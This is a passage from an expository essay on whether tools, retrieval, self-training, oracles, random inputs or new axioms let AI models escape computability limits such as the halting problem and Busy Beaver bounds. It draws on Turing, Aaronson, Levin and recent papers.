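Looking facts up, as Mohsin and colleagues propose, gives a model answers that its weights do not contain. Premise 1 of the impossibility argument describes a program that receives no further input, so whether the argument still applies depends on where the input comes from. A source is computable if some finite program could generate everything it supplies. Input from a computable source can move the limit but never remove it, because the model and the source together amount to one larger program.

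### The merging argument

Let M be the program that runs the model, including its weights, prompt and memory. Let S be a program that answers M's requests. A third program, P, combines M and S.

1. P runs M until M either prints a statement or sends a request.
2. If M prints a statement, P prints it too and returns to step 1.
3. If M sends a request, P runs S on it, using anything S has stored from earlier requests.
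4. P gives the answer to M and returns to step 1.

P prints exactly what the model M prints when M is connected to the source S. P is a finite program that takes no further input, so it satisfies premise 1. If everything P prints is true, there is a true arithmetic statement that P never prints. This need not be the one M would never print alone, because S may have supplied that one.

Burgin (2007), in *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, states that any finite number of computable devices is equivalent to one Turing machine, provided that a computable device also controls how they interact. Zhang applies the same reasoning to any AI whose training, reasoning and tools are all algorithms.

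Burgin's condition about control matters because timing can carry information. Suppose one device writes only 0s on a shared tape and another writes only 1s. The tape then records the order in which they wrote. If no program could produce that order, it is an uncomputable input, and no program could produce the tape. Burgin also claims that two clocks whose speeds have an irrational ratio are enough to create such an order, but this is wrong as stated. If the ratio is the square root of 2 and the clocks start together, a program can calculate the order of their ticks.

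P is about as long as M and S put together. No n-bit program can print an upper bound on B(m) for m much larger than n, so adding the source raises the limit set by size by at most about the length of S. A thousand copies of the same source raise it by barely more than one copy does, because P needs to contain the source only once.

The same number of bits can move the limit set by axioms much further. If a model is limited to ZF, a source that supplies the axiom of choice and the axiom about subtle cardinals lets it settle the 215-state machine, just as a prompt containing them would. But if the stronger theory is consistent, the model and the source together cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n of 493 or more, because of the size of House's machine for that theory.

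*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers any computable system that always replies, may answer "unknown" and never gives a wrong answer, whether it is a neural network, a solver or a mixture. Imamura's theorem implies that, however many tools it has, such a system must say "unknown" about some statements that PA proves or refutes, and not only about statements that are independent of PA.

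A system that runs as a program, always replies and is never wrong must answer "unknown" to some questions that Peano arithmetic (PA) can settle. Otherwise it could be used to solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which no program can solve. To guess a machine's answer, one would ask the system whether the machine will halt and answer "yes", and treat "unknown" as "no". A system that may search forever instead of replying can avoid this gap, since it will eventually find every proof in PA.

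### Code interpreters and proof checkers

A code interpreter is a program, so it is a computable source. With unlimited storage, it can still supply the external memory that a model with only its context window lacks. If the model already has unlimited memory, the interpreter saves time and prevents slips.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, call a Python interpreter an "oracle", but their proof that it lets a model reach answers it would otherwise almost never produce uses a random oracle rather than Python. A random oracle is an imagined box that returns a random string of m bits for each new query and repeats that string if the query comes up again. A model without the box has to guess the string, and is right with probability 2<sup>−m</sup>. A Python interpreter could not replace the box either, because the box's answers follow no rule. The box idealizes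 real hash functions such as SHA-256, which a model with enough room to write could compute step by step because they follow rules.

Lin and Xu's second theorem comes closer to describing the practical benefit of an interpreter. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while working through the same checks in words takes tens of millions. With a limit of one million tokens, only a model with an interpreter can finish, although both could finish without the limit.

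Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit in *MathConstraint*. They generated 329 combinatorial problems of 39 types, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to give a solution or state correctly that none exists, and a solver checked the answer. In one condition the model answered directly, and in the other it could use Python and general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds.

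With tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended thinking, rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. The six frontier models gained an average of 28 percentage points, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 39.5% to 36.5%. Cutting the number of rounds from eight to four lowered scores by up to 37 points.

These gains are large, but a solver had already settled every problem when Pati and colleagues built the test. The results therefore show how much faster and more reliable tools make a model only on problems that a program can solve, and are not evidence about any other problems.

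A proof checker adds a different kind of reliability, but only for statements provable from its axioms. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) notes this difference between checking a proof and checking a translation into formal language. A model might therefore prove a badly translated version of Goldbach's conjecture, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

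### Documents, second models and new weights

A fixed document store is a finite string, and the software that searches it is a program. Together they form a computable source about as long as the store. A petabyte of documents holds 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, a thousand times as many as a trillion 8-bit weights. Adding these documents to the model would raise the limit set by size from about 200 billion states to roughly 150 trillion. Even this is only an upper bound, since ordinary documents contain very little information about halting. Documents help a model by supplying facts, methods and finished proofs that it would otherwise have to search for.

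A second language model with fixed weights is another program. It may use other methods or catch mistakes that the first one misses, but if the models have no memory beyond their context windows, the pair is still a finite automaton. If each model has 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible windows and selects tokens deterministically, the pair must stop or start repeating within about 10<sup>10,000,000</sup> exchanges.

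Training a model on its own output changes its weights, but the training procedure is also a program. If its random numbers also come from a program, the original weights, the training code and the number one million are enough to describe the weights after a million rounds. The limit set by size therefore barely rises, even if training produces a much larger model. If a proof checker selects the output to train on, the checker's axioms still limit what the model can prove. The benefit is that the model learns to find quickly what it once found only after a long search.

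Some researchers argue that self-training has a stricter limit. Lin and Xu cite a theorem that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers cannot make a model produce text to which the original model gave probability zero. The theorem alone rules out little, because a standard transformer gives every token some positive probability unless rounding or the token-selection rule reduces it to zero. The practical obstacle is that a correct proof may be so improbable that it is never sampled during training.

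A model can also keep updating its weights with new facts while people use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that one such system filled up quickly. In one configuration, the model recalled 37.6% of 3,000 facts and 31.1% of 10,000, while its stored information grew only from about 34,000 bits to about 50,000. In another run, with 100,000 facts, it recalled 3.6%, worse than guessing. Better methods may store far more, but any finite set of weights holds finitely many facts. If the facts come from a computable source, the model, the updating rule and the source again form one program.

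### Retrieval as an "absolute escape"

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about documents. It builds on *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that every computable language model must disagree somewhere with some computable set of correct answers. Shi and colleagues accept that a model cannot escape such results on its own, but they treat retrieval, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, as an oracle that provides an "absolute escape". The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes from Xu and colleagues' result that retrieval and human intervention are indispensable, because models cannot fully correct this limitation themselves.

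Shi and colleagues prove that there are correct answers on which every ordinary model sometimes errs but a model with an oracle never does.

1. Take any model h and a question s that asks h about its own answer to s. Suppose h answers "blue". The oracle's answer to s is defined to be "The answer is not 'blue'", and whatever the oracle answers counts as correct. So h is wrong.
2. Build a second model that sends every question to the oracle and copies the reply. It is always right, because the oracle's replies are the correct answers by definition.

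The second model succeeds because it is given the answers, which don't have to be hard to compute. For a single model h, a short script could run h on the question and print "The answer is not", followed by h's answer. This script is an ordinary program, and it can replace the oracle in the proof.

The theorem states that there is a single answer key on which every model fails, but in the proof the key depends on the model. Giving each possible model its own question, as Mohsin and colleagues do, fixes this, and no program can then produce the key. The repaired theorem is true, but a document store cannot serve as its oracle.

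An oracle in this sense correctly answers every one of infinitely many questions, including those that no program can answer in general. A document store has only finitely many entries. If none of them answers a question, the model has to work out the answer itself, guess or abstain.

Shi and colleagues define an ordinary model as any computable function from text to a probability distribution over answers. By the merging argument, a model with a fixed document store fits this definition. The first half of their theorem therefore applies to it, as does their earlier theorem that every ordinary model errs on infinitely many halting questions. They argue that larger models do not escape the limit because "A larger Turing Machine is still a Turing Machine", and the same reasoning applies to a Turing machine with a database.

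Even a model with a true oracle would be limited, because one could define a second answer key that contradicts the model and oracle together, just as the first key contradicted h.

Shi and colleagues propose continual learning as a second way around the limit. They estimate that a model h that learns new information d has a capacity of about K(h) + K(d|h), where K(d|h) is the length of the shortest program that produces d when given h. This agrees with the merging argument, since the limit rises only by the amount of new information.

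Shi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on invented scientific facts, such as that the element "Aurorium" is a superconductor at room temperature. They compared retrieval alone, weight updates alone, and a hybrid that started with retrieval and trained the model on facts users often requested. Each system answered 1,000 questions. The researchers also measured how much each system's score fell on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and how well it performed when they corrupted 15% of the data.

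| System | Accuracy | Fall on TriviaQA | Score with 15% corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | about 98.6% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Weight updates alone | about 81.0% | 12.4% | not applicable |
| Hybrid | about 96.5% | 1.1% | 92.3% |

Training made the hybrid more expensive at first, but its average cost per question fell below that of retrieval alone after about 287 questions.

These experiments give useful results about storing facts, but they do not test whether a model can escape computability limits. Mistral-7B could not have known the invented facts beforehand, so reading them in a document helped. The questions asked about stored facts, not about halting, so a simple lookup table could have answered all of them. Retrieval alone also missed about 14 questions in 1,000, while the model in the theorem misses none.

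### Models that keep receiving new input

The merging argument requires a program S for the source of the model's inputs, but nobody can write down such a program for a model in use. The model receives web pages and messages that did not exist when its developers trained it, and the developers may replace it within months. One can therefore argue that the model is not confined to any program fixed in advance. This is the best reply to the merging argument, and it predates language models. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* presents interactive systems, whose output can influence their later input, as able to solve a wider class of problems than Turing machines.

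*Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) tries to prove that a system goes beyond every predefined Turing machine if, given any machine that lists computable functions, it can construct a function missing from the list. If the listed functions are f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> and so on, each defined for every whole number, then the function whose value at n is f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1 is missing, because it differs from every f<sub>n</sub> at n. But a simple program can carry out this construction. Adding that program to the machine produces a slightly longer list, from which another function is missing. Ammon also mentions Prasse and Rittgen's opposing view that interactive machines cannot compute anything that Turing machines cannot.

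Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) give a more careful version in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*. They agree that a single fixed model is only a finite automaton that reads and writes text. They then consider a "lineage", an endless sequence of models in which each inherits what the previous one learned. They show that lineages can do things no Turing machine can, and call this power "super-Turing".

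The extra power comes from allowing any sequence of successors, including sequences that no program could generate. If a program built each new model from computable data, the whole lineage would be one program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen themselves deny that lineages can solve undecidable problems.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had earlier studied computers that people keep upgrading, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*. They explain that the schedule of upgrades is in general not computable, so no machine given in advance can reproduce the whole endless process. An ordinary Turing machine can, however, reproduce any finite part of it.

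Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, give an example of a connected machine that no program can imitate. It receives the digits of an uncomputable number one at a time and writes down double each digit. No program could produce this output, but the machine only doubles digits, so all of the uncomputability comes from the input. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical intractability*, calls it a "trivial insight" that a physical process that generated something uncomputable could be used to compute the uncomputable.

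The merging argument shows that if no program can match the connected model's output, no program can produce its input. A program that could produce the input, including any replies to the model's own messages, could be combined with the model into a single program that produces the same output.

An input does not remove the bound just because nobody knows it in advance. Suppose a colleague will send a model either the digits of π or the digits of e, and has not yet decided which. One of two programs will describe the model and its input together, and both programs have limits.

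A model's initial limit need not be permanent. Every d bits of new input can raise the size-based limit by up to about d bits, and a single new axiom can let the model prove statements it could not prove before. A model that keeps receiving input may therefore exceed any particular bound calculated from its original weights. But if the entire input stream is computable, there is a fixed limit that the model will never exceed, even if nobody knows which program produces the stream.

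Martin Davis pointed out in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* that no one can tell from a finite part of a stream whether the whole stream is computable. A program could have printed whatever a model has received so far, if only by containing a copy of it, and the same input could also be the beginning of an uncomputable stream.

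## Inputs that no program could produce: oracles, advice and random numbers

The merging argument works only if a program can replace the source. If none can, the model and the source together are not a program, and the argument no longer rules out their settling all of arithmetic. The benefit to the model then depends on what the input contains. A list of correct answers to halting questions would settle Goldbach's conjecture, while an endless string of coin tosses, also uncomputable, would almost certainly not help.

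### Turing's oracle machines

Turing described the first kind of input, the oracle, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He imagined it as an unspecified means of answering a certain class of mathematical questions, and said only one thing about its nature, that "it cannot be a machine". An oracle machine mechanically follows an ordinary table of rules except in one special state. In that state, the oracle answers the question marked on the tape, and the machine moves to one of two other states depending on whether the answer is yes or no.

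Turing's oracle answers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y with a certain property?", where a program can check the property. The twin prime conjecture has this form, because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. Turing showed that the Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form too. It is also equivalent to a simpler statement, that the 744-state machine never halts.

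Most later accounts use a weaker oracle that answers only halting questions. A machine with this oracle can settle any non-halting statement with one question. For example, it can find out whether ZF is consistent by asking whether the 215-state machine halts. It can also calculate every Busy Beaver number.

The conjecture about prime pairs is harder. A machine with a halting oracle could go through the whole numbers and ask the oracle whether a search for a prime pair larger than each one would halt. If the machine stopped at the first "no", it would run forever exactly when the conjecture is true. So the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that this machine never halts, but the machine uses the oracle, and the oracle answers questions only about ordinary machines.

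A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the first one, but it could not answer the same questions about machines that use the stronger oracle. Turing observed that his earlier proof applies directly to machines that can all consult the same oracle.

### Busy Beavers with an oracle

Each oracle has its own Busy Beaver function. Aaronson defines BB<sub>1</sub>(n) as the most steps that any halting n-state machine can take when it has an oracle for BB. BB<sub>1</sub> eventually outgrows every function that a machine with this oracle can compute. BB<sub>2</sub> is defined the same way, with an oracle for BB<sub>1</sub>, and so on.

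The exact values of BB<sub>1</sub> depend on arbitrary details, such as how a machine writes its question on the tape. Aaronson therefore also proposed the Beeping Busy Beaver function, BBB(n), which needs no oracle. Each machine has one state that beeps whenever the machine leaves it. BBB(n) is the latest step on which any n-state machine that beeps only finitely often can beep. Aaronson found a three-state machine that last beeps on step 55 and then runs forever without beeping, whereas no three-state machine that halts takes more than 21 steps.

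As Aaronson notes in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, BBB grows uncomputably fast even with an oracle for BB. The example of prime pairs suggests why. A machine that beeps at every pair it finds will beep infinitely often if and only if the conjecture is true, so determining which machines eventually stop beeping means answering questions that a halting oracle cannot answer in general.

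BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* gives exact values for another version. In the lambda calculus, a program is an expression, and running it means simplifying it by fixed rules. The Busy Beaver function for this notation gives the size, in bits, of the largest fully simplified expression that an n-bit expression can produce. According to the wiki, John Tromp introduced a version with an oracle in August 2025. It adds a symbol that, applied to a fully simplified expression of s bits, turns into the ordinary function's value for s.

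| Size of the starting expression, in bits | Largest result without the oracle | Largest result with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 266 |
| 14 | 14 | more than 2.85 × 10<sup>78</sup> |
| 15 | 15 | more than 10<sup>10<sup>40</sup></sup> |

The 12-bit champion uses the oracle twice. It first applies the symbol to a four-bit expression and gets the number 4, which takes 26 bits to write in this notation. It then applies the symbol to that 26-bit expression and gets the number 52, which takes 266 bits.

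### Arithmetic truth

An oracle for BB settles every statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers. An oracle for BB<sub>1</sub> also settles statements of the form "for every x there is a y", and each further function allows one more alternation between "for all" and "there is". Any arithmetic statement has finitely many alternations, so an oracle for some function in the sequence settles it.

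No single BB<sub>k</sub> is enough to decide every arithmetic statement. The halting questions about machines with an oracle for BB<sub>k</sub> can be written as arithmetic statements, and no machine with that oracle can answer them all. An oracle for the truth of every arithmetic statement is therefore stronger than every BB<sub>k</sub> oracle. Machines with this stronger oracle have their own halting problem, which the language of arithmetic cannot express.

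If a language model with a halting oracle never made a mistake, it would therefore still miss some true arithmetic statement. But it would have no bound on statements that a program never halts, which include the consistency of ZF and the values of BB that ZF cannot prove.

### Advice

An oracle answers infinitely many questions, but a person with a single question needs far less. Advice, a correct finite string that the recipient may be unable to derive or check, might be enough. The number BB(n) is advice that settles the halting question for every n-state machine, and any larger number would also work.

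BB(215) is far too long to write in decimal, but the transition table of the 215-state champion identifies it in about 4,200 bits. Aaronson points out that a much shorter message would not be enough, for the same reason that a short program cannot print the number. The recipient could run the champion and use its running time as the time limit for every other 215-state machine. No computer could finish this calculation in practice, but the recipient would know that it would eventually end.

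The recipient also has to trust the sender, because running the supposed champion confirms only a lower bound on BB(n). In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for more than 7.4 × 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps, and it still held the record when Aaronson wrote his survey in 2020. If somebody had presented it as the six-state champion, running it would not have revealed the error. Others later showed that it was not the champion by finding machines that run for much longer before halting.

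Cleverer forms of advice all have the same problem. Aaronson imagines a wizard who sends messages that lead from each Busy Beaver number to the next, and he explains that the recipient would have to trust the wizard. If the recipient had a reliable test for correct messages, a program could try every possible message until one passed, and so compute BB without the wizard. A proof can make a particular value checkable, as the Rocq proof did for BB(5), but then a program could have found the value by searching for proofs. Above a theory's cut-off, no such proof exists in that theory.

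Any sufficiently large number will do, so a recipient who gets explicit numbers from ten advisers can use the largest, and only one of the ten numbers needs to be large enough. This does not work if the advisers send machines instead, because one machine might never halt and the recipient would wait for it forever.

Aaronson also asks how long the wizard's messages need to be. Describing an (n + 1)-state champion from scratch takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n bits. He proves that someone who already knows BB(n) needs at most on the order of n bits, and asks whether on the order of log n bits would be enough. Bruce Smith observed that the messages could not in general be shorter than that.

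For the version that measures programs in bits, Chaitin's work shows that the longest halting time of any n-bit program determines the first n digits of Ω, except for a number of final digits proportional to log n. A message that supplies those missing digits and the next one is enough to find the longest halting time for n + 1 bits.

Aaronson asked whether fewer bits might be enough, perhaps a constant number. A sharper argument has since reduced the number to the order of log log n for almost all n (the exceptions make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers). The argument counts the halting programs of exactly n + 1 bits and does not need the information about longer programs that the digits of Ω also contain. The improvement does not apply to Turing machines measured by their number of states, and nobody has shown that a constant number of bits is enough.

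The messages are short, but the recipient would have to trust each one, since an error at one step could make all later values wrong.

### What coin tosses add

Many language models choose tokens at random. If a program generates the random numbers, their sequence is computable. Coin tosses, or a device that measures a quantum process, may produce an uncomputable one. There are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many computable sequences, so an endless series of fair tosses has probability zero of matching any of them. As *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013) remarks, a machine can therefore produce an uncomputable sequence with probability one just by printing its random bits.

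But this does not let the machine produce any particular uncomputable sequence. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) uses a kind of voting argument to prove that if a machine that tosses coins has a positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence, then an ordinary program can print it too. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) credits Gerald Sacks with an independent proof.

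1. Suppose the machine prints the sequence X with probability r. Choose a fraction q that is slightly less than r.
2. Choose an opening stretch of X so long that the runs that print it but then depart from X have a total probability below q. Such a stretch exists, because the probability of departing only after a given point shrinks towards zero as that point moves further along.
3. To find the first k digits of X, simulate the machine on all possible coin tosses. Wait until runs with a total probability above q have printed the opening stretch and agree on the first k digits.
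4. The runs that print X have probability r, so this agreement will eventually occur. Runs that depart from X are too improbable to reach q, so the agreed digits must be correct.

The values of BB form a single sequence, as do the correct answers to all halting questions. A machine with coin tosses therefore has no chance of printing either in full. If a randomized program instead answered halting questions separately, and got each one right with probability above two thirds, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem by simulating all the coin tosses and taking the same kind of majority vote.

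The theorem does not cover tasks with many acceptable results. For example, coin tosses easily produce strings of high program-size complexity, although no program can produce such a string much longer than the program itself. With positive probability, coin tosses can also produce a sequence containing infinitely many 1s whose positions no computable function bounds from above, but such a sequence almost certainly does not reveal which programs halt. Aaronson shows that even a function that eventually outgrows every computable function need not be enough to solve the halting problem.

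### Completing arithmetic at random

Gödel and Rosser showed that no program can extend PA to a consistent theory that settles every arithmetic statement. Such an extension is called a consistent completion of PA. There are infinitely many, because some of the added axioms may be false, so the theorem about single sequences does not rule out that coin tosses could produce one.

Random choices can consistently complete some theories that no program can. Levin's *Forbidden Information* mentions an artificial example in which a program can list pairs of axioms, and choosing one from each pair at random gives a consistent completion with probability 99%. For PA, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that the chance is zero.

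Bienvenu and Porter prove that the chance that a machine using coin tosses produces even the first n answers of some consistent completion of PA falls towards zero as n grows. They also prove that a program can calculate a bound on how fast it falls.

Levin gives a sharper bound for what amounts to the Consistent Guessing Problem, in which any guess is acceptable for a program that runs forever. A randomized guesser succeeds on all n-bit programs at once with probability at most about 2<sup>−n</sup>, up to a factor that grows slowly with n.

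This is close to the best possible result, since one can guess how many of the programs halt, a number of about n bits that determines the rest, and be right with probability roughly 2<sup>−n</sup>. So although the task has many acceptable results, no strategy does much better than guessing the advice.

Some random sequences do determine which programs halt. One is Ω, which passes every test of randomness that a program could apply. Levin cites Frank Stephan's theorem that every random sequence from which a program could compute a consistent completion of PA also determines which programs halt. Together, these sequences have probability zero, so nobody can expect to get one by tossing coins.

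### Random axioms

Coin tosses can still supply true statements that PA cannot prove, such as the statement that the recorded string has high complexity. For a million tosses, the claim that the complexity is at least 999,000 is false with probability less than 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so we could add it to PA as an axiom with almost no risk.

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, asked what such axioms would let us prove. Their method lets us draw a claim at random from a finite list and add it as an axiom, provided we can first prove that at most a small share of the claims are false. Each draw uses up part of a total risk fixed in advance, and the chance of adding any false axiom is at most that total.

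The method is safe, but it does not help with any question chosen in advance. If it proves a given statement with a probability greater than the agreed risk, then PA could already prove that statement. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, PA proves that at most one of them is false, and two of them would each be enough to prove a statement S. PA then proves that at least one of those two claims is true. S follows either way, so PA proves S without drawing any claim. If PA cannot prove S, at most one claim in the list can be enough to prove it, so the chance of drawing such a claim is at most one in a thousand, the same as the risk we accepted of drawing a false one.

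So random axioms prove facts about the strings that were drawn, but they don't help prove Goldbach's conjecture or the consistency of ZF. They may make proofs shorter. Bienvenu and colleagues show that some proofs with random axioms must become enormously longer when converted into ordinary proofs, unless the problem classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most complexity theorists believe they are not.

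Axioms of the same form become much more powerful if someone chooses the strings well. Let r<sub>n</sub> be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, that has no program shorter than n bits. If, for infinitely many n, we add the axiom that r<sub>n</sub> has this property, PA can prove every true non-halting statement. Every n-bit string before r<sub>n</sub> has a shorter program, and running all the programs shorter than n bits in parallel will eventually find one for each string. The time this takes is an upper bound on how long any halting program of slightly fewer than n bits can run.

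The axiom about r<sub>n</sub> is therefore another form of advice about halting, and it has the same drawback, since a reader can confirm that the earlier strings are compressible but not that r<sub>n</sub> is incompressible. If the axioms are less precise, and give only n minus a suitable multiple of log n as a lower bound on the complexity of each r<sub>n</sub>, they no longer prove every true non-halting statement.

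### Could a measurement supply uncomputable data?

A model connected to a laboratory instrument receives numbers from nature. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a program could compute anything a physical device can. It is a claim about physics, so mathematics cannot prove it. Quantum randomness need not contradict the thesis. A program can calculate the probabilities, and random outcomes alone do not let a device compute anything specific that a program could not.

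A theorem that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published in 1981 appears to support the opposite conclusion. They showed that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can turn a computable starting shape into an uncomputable result. A wave that is the same in every direction from a central point illustrates how this happens.

1. Number all programs, and run them in parallel. When the nth program to halt turns out to be program number a, add a ripple to the starting shape. At distance 1 from the centre, the ripple has height zero and slope 2<sup>−a</sup>, and nowhere is it higher than 2<sup>−a−n</sup>.
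2. Later ripples are so low that a program can calculate the combined shape to any accuracy by including enough of the early ones.
3. If the wave starts at rest and travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time 1 equals the starting height at distance 1 plus the starting slope there.
4. The starting height there is zero, and the slope is the sum of 2<sup>−a</sup> over all programs that halt. In binary, the digit in place a is 1 exactly if program a halts.

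The height at the centre therefore encodes the entire halting problem, but so did the starting slope. The wave only moved that information to where an instrument could read it as a height. Someone preparing this wave would have to make every ripple. A program that halts after an immense number of others have halted contributes a ripple far lower than the width of an atom, and at that scale the equation no longer describes any real material.

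Other proposals for hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what Turing machines can do, have similar requirements. An accelerating machine would take one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. After two seconds it would have finished infinitely many steps, and could report whether a program ever halted. Hava Siegelmann described neural networks that can compute things Turing machines can't if their weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Martin Davis objected that these networks get uncomputable results only because somebody has put uncomputable numbers into them. He is right, but his objection does not show that nature contains no such numbers.

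Suppose the binary digits of some physical constant are exactly those of Ω. An instrument has finite precision, so it would give only finitely many of them. A measurement accurate to 18 decimal digits, about as good as the best atomic clocks, provides roughly 60 bits. The table of a 215-state Busy Beaver champion would require more than 1,260 decimal digits.

More precise instruments would supply more digits, but a proof or calculation can use only finitely many. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) relies on the fact that a halting computation reads only finitely many bits of its oracle. For any single answer, then, a perfect physical oracle would do no more than a finite piece of advice, and it would be just as hard to check. If the digits matched the answer to every halting question that people have settled by other means, that would be evidence that the next digit is also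 correct, but a constant with different later digits would have passed the same tests.

Levin proposes a principle that would rule out useful sources of this kind altogether. It concerns mutual information, the number of bits that one saves by describing two strings together instead of separately. Levin's Independence Postulate states that if an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world, then the mutual information of X and Y is less than

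k + n + c,

where c is a small constant. A short statement defines the digits of Ω, for example, and a web address locates a file. According to the postulate, even a file of a trillion bits can contain only about as much information about Ω as the statement and the address have bits. The file may be as complex as one likes in other respects.

The physical Church-Turing thesis is weaker than the postulate, because it excludes only sources that would produce an uncomputable answer in full. Levin notes that such a thesis does not restrict finite strings, all of which are computable, whereas the postulate does. The postulate also covers consistent completions of PA. Levin proves that any table of consistent guesses for all n-bit programs shares nearly n bits of information with the digits of Ω, so for large n the postulate implies that nobody will find such a table anywhere.

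Levin supports the postulate with theorems showing that, except with very small probability, neither running a program on a string nor adding random bits to it can significantly increase its information about a fixed target. If physical processes consist only of such steps, they cannot create this information. But Levin accepts that the theorems cannot rule out an elementary process in nature that has the information from the start. He compares the postulate to the principle that no engine can draw power from uniform heat, which is also not a mathematical theorem.

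Even if it is true, the postulate excludes only a source of unlimited information about halting. The statement, the address and the constant could easily add up to hundreds or thousands of bits, and a single bit is enough to record whether one particular machine halts. So the postulate does not prevent someone from writing down a true axiom that ZF cannot prove.

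## New axioms and the people who propose them

Mathematicians propose axioms that ZF cannot prove, and they have reasons for believing them. The easiest to defend is the statement that a theory they already rely on is consistent.

### Adding the consistency of a theory

If T is a sound theory, such as PA, then Con(T) is true but T cannot prove it. Adding Con(T) as an axiom produces T + Con(T), which is still sound and proves more than T. For example, ZF + Con(ZF) proves in a few lines that the 215-state machine never halts. The argument for adding Con(T) is that accepting a theory seems to commit us to its consistency. As *Truth and Turing* points out, nobody would work in PA while believing that Con(PA) was false.

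The new theory has a gap of the same kind. The second incompleteness theorem applies to T + Con(T) as well, so it cannot prove its own consistency. One can add that statement too, and then another. Starting from a theory F, Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, writes the resulting tower as

F<sub>0</sub> = F, F<sub>i</sub> = F<sub>i−1</sub> + Con(F<sub>i−1</sub>).

A program can list the axioms of every theory in this tower, so a model can move up the tower without outside help. Even together, these theories neither prove nor disprove some arithmetic statements.

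Even if T is consistent, adding Con(T) can create a contradiction. For example, let T be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, so Con(T) is true. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and any contradiction in PA would also be one in T, so T proves that T is inconsistent. Adding Con(T) therefore creates a contradiction. *Inexhaustibility* (2003), by the logician Torkel Franzén, accordingly starts from axioms that we recognize as correct, and such axioms can always be extended in this way. Aaronson tells a commenter that someone who doubts PA in the first place should find nothing reassuring in PA + Con(PA).

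### Past every finite stage

The process need not stop after finitely many steps. Let F<sub>ω</sub> be the theory that contains all of F<sub>0</sub>, F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub>, .... This is also a theory, so we can add Con(F<sub>ω</sub>) to get F<sub>ω+1</sub>, and continue. The subscripts are ordinals, which are position numbers that continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. Turing studied such sequences, which he called ordinal logics, in the thesis where he introduced oracles. He asked whether every problem would become solvable at some stage.

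At stage ω, F<sub>ω</sub> has infinitely many new axioms, so we can specify it only through a program that lists them, and Con(F<sub>ω</sub>) is a statement about that program's output. Two programs may list the same axioms even if F cannot prove that they do, and the two versions of Con(F<sub>ω</sub>) can then differ in strength. A notation is a number that encodes such a program, and each infinite ordinal that has a notation has infinitely many.

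Turing exploited this freedom. Suppose a machine M never halts. In Aaronson's version of the proof, a program P lists axioms as follows.

1. P lists the axioms of F.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, P checks whether M halts within t steps. If it does not, P lists Con(F<sub>t</sub>).
3. If M does halt within t steps, P instead lists the statement that P's own theory is consistent.

Since M never halts, P never lists the axiom in step 3, and P's theory is an ordinary version of F<sub>ω</sub>. F can prove that if M did halt, P's theory would include its own consistency as an axiom and would therefore be inconsistent. The next stage adds the axiom that P's theory is consistent, so it proves that M never halts.

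Every true non-halting statement thus has a proof at stage ω + 1 for some choice of notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that the infinite sequence contributes nothing to the proof, so this is not an escape from Gödel's theorem. The same trick works in a single step. A program can list the axioms of PA, test one more even number after each axiom, and add 0 = 1 to the list if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. PA can prove that if the list is consistent, the conjecture is true. So PA plus the statement that the list is consistent proves Goldbach's conjecture, but only someone who already knows that the conjecture is true can know that the program lists PA.

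Turing wrote that his completeness theorem was "of no value", because a proof of Fermat's last theorem obtained from it would assume Fermat's theorem when it accepted a certain formula as the name of an ordinal.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing's own sequences used a principle somewhat stronger than consistency. He hoped they would also prove every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y", such as the twin prime conjecture if it is true. Solomon Feferman settled the question in 1962 by comparing what sequences built on different principles can prove.

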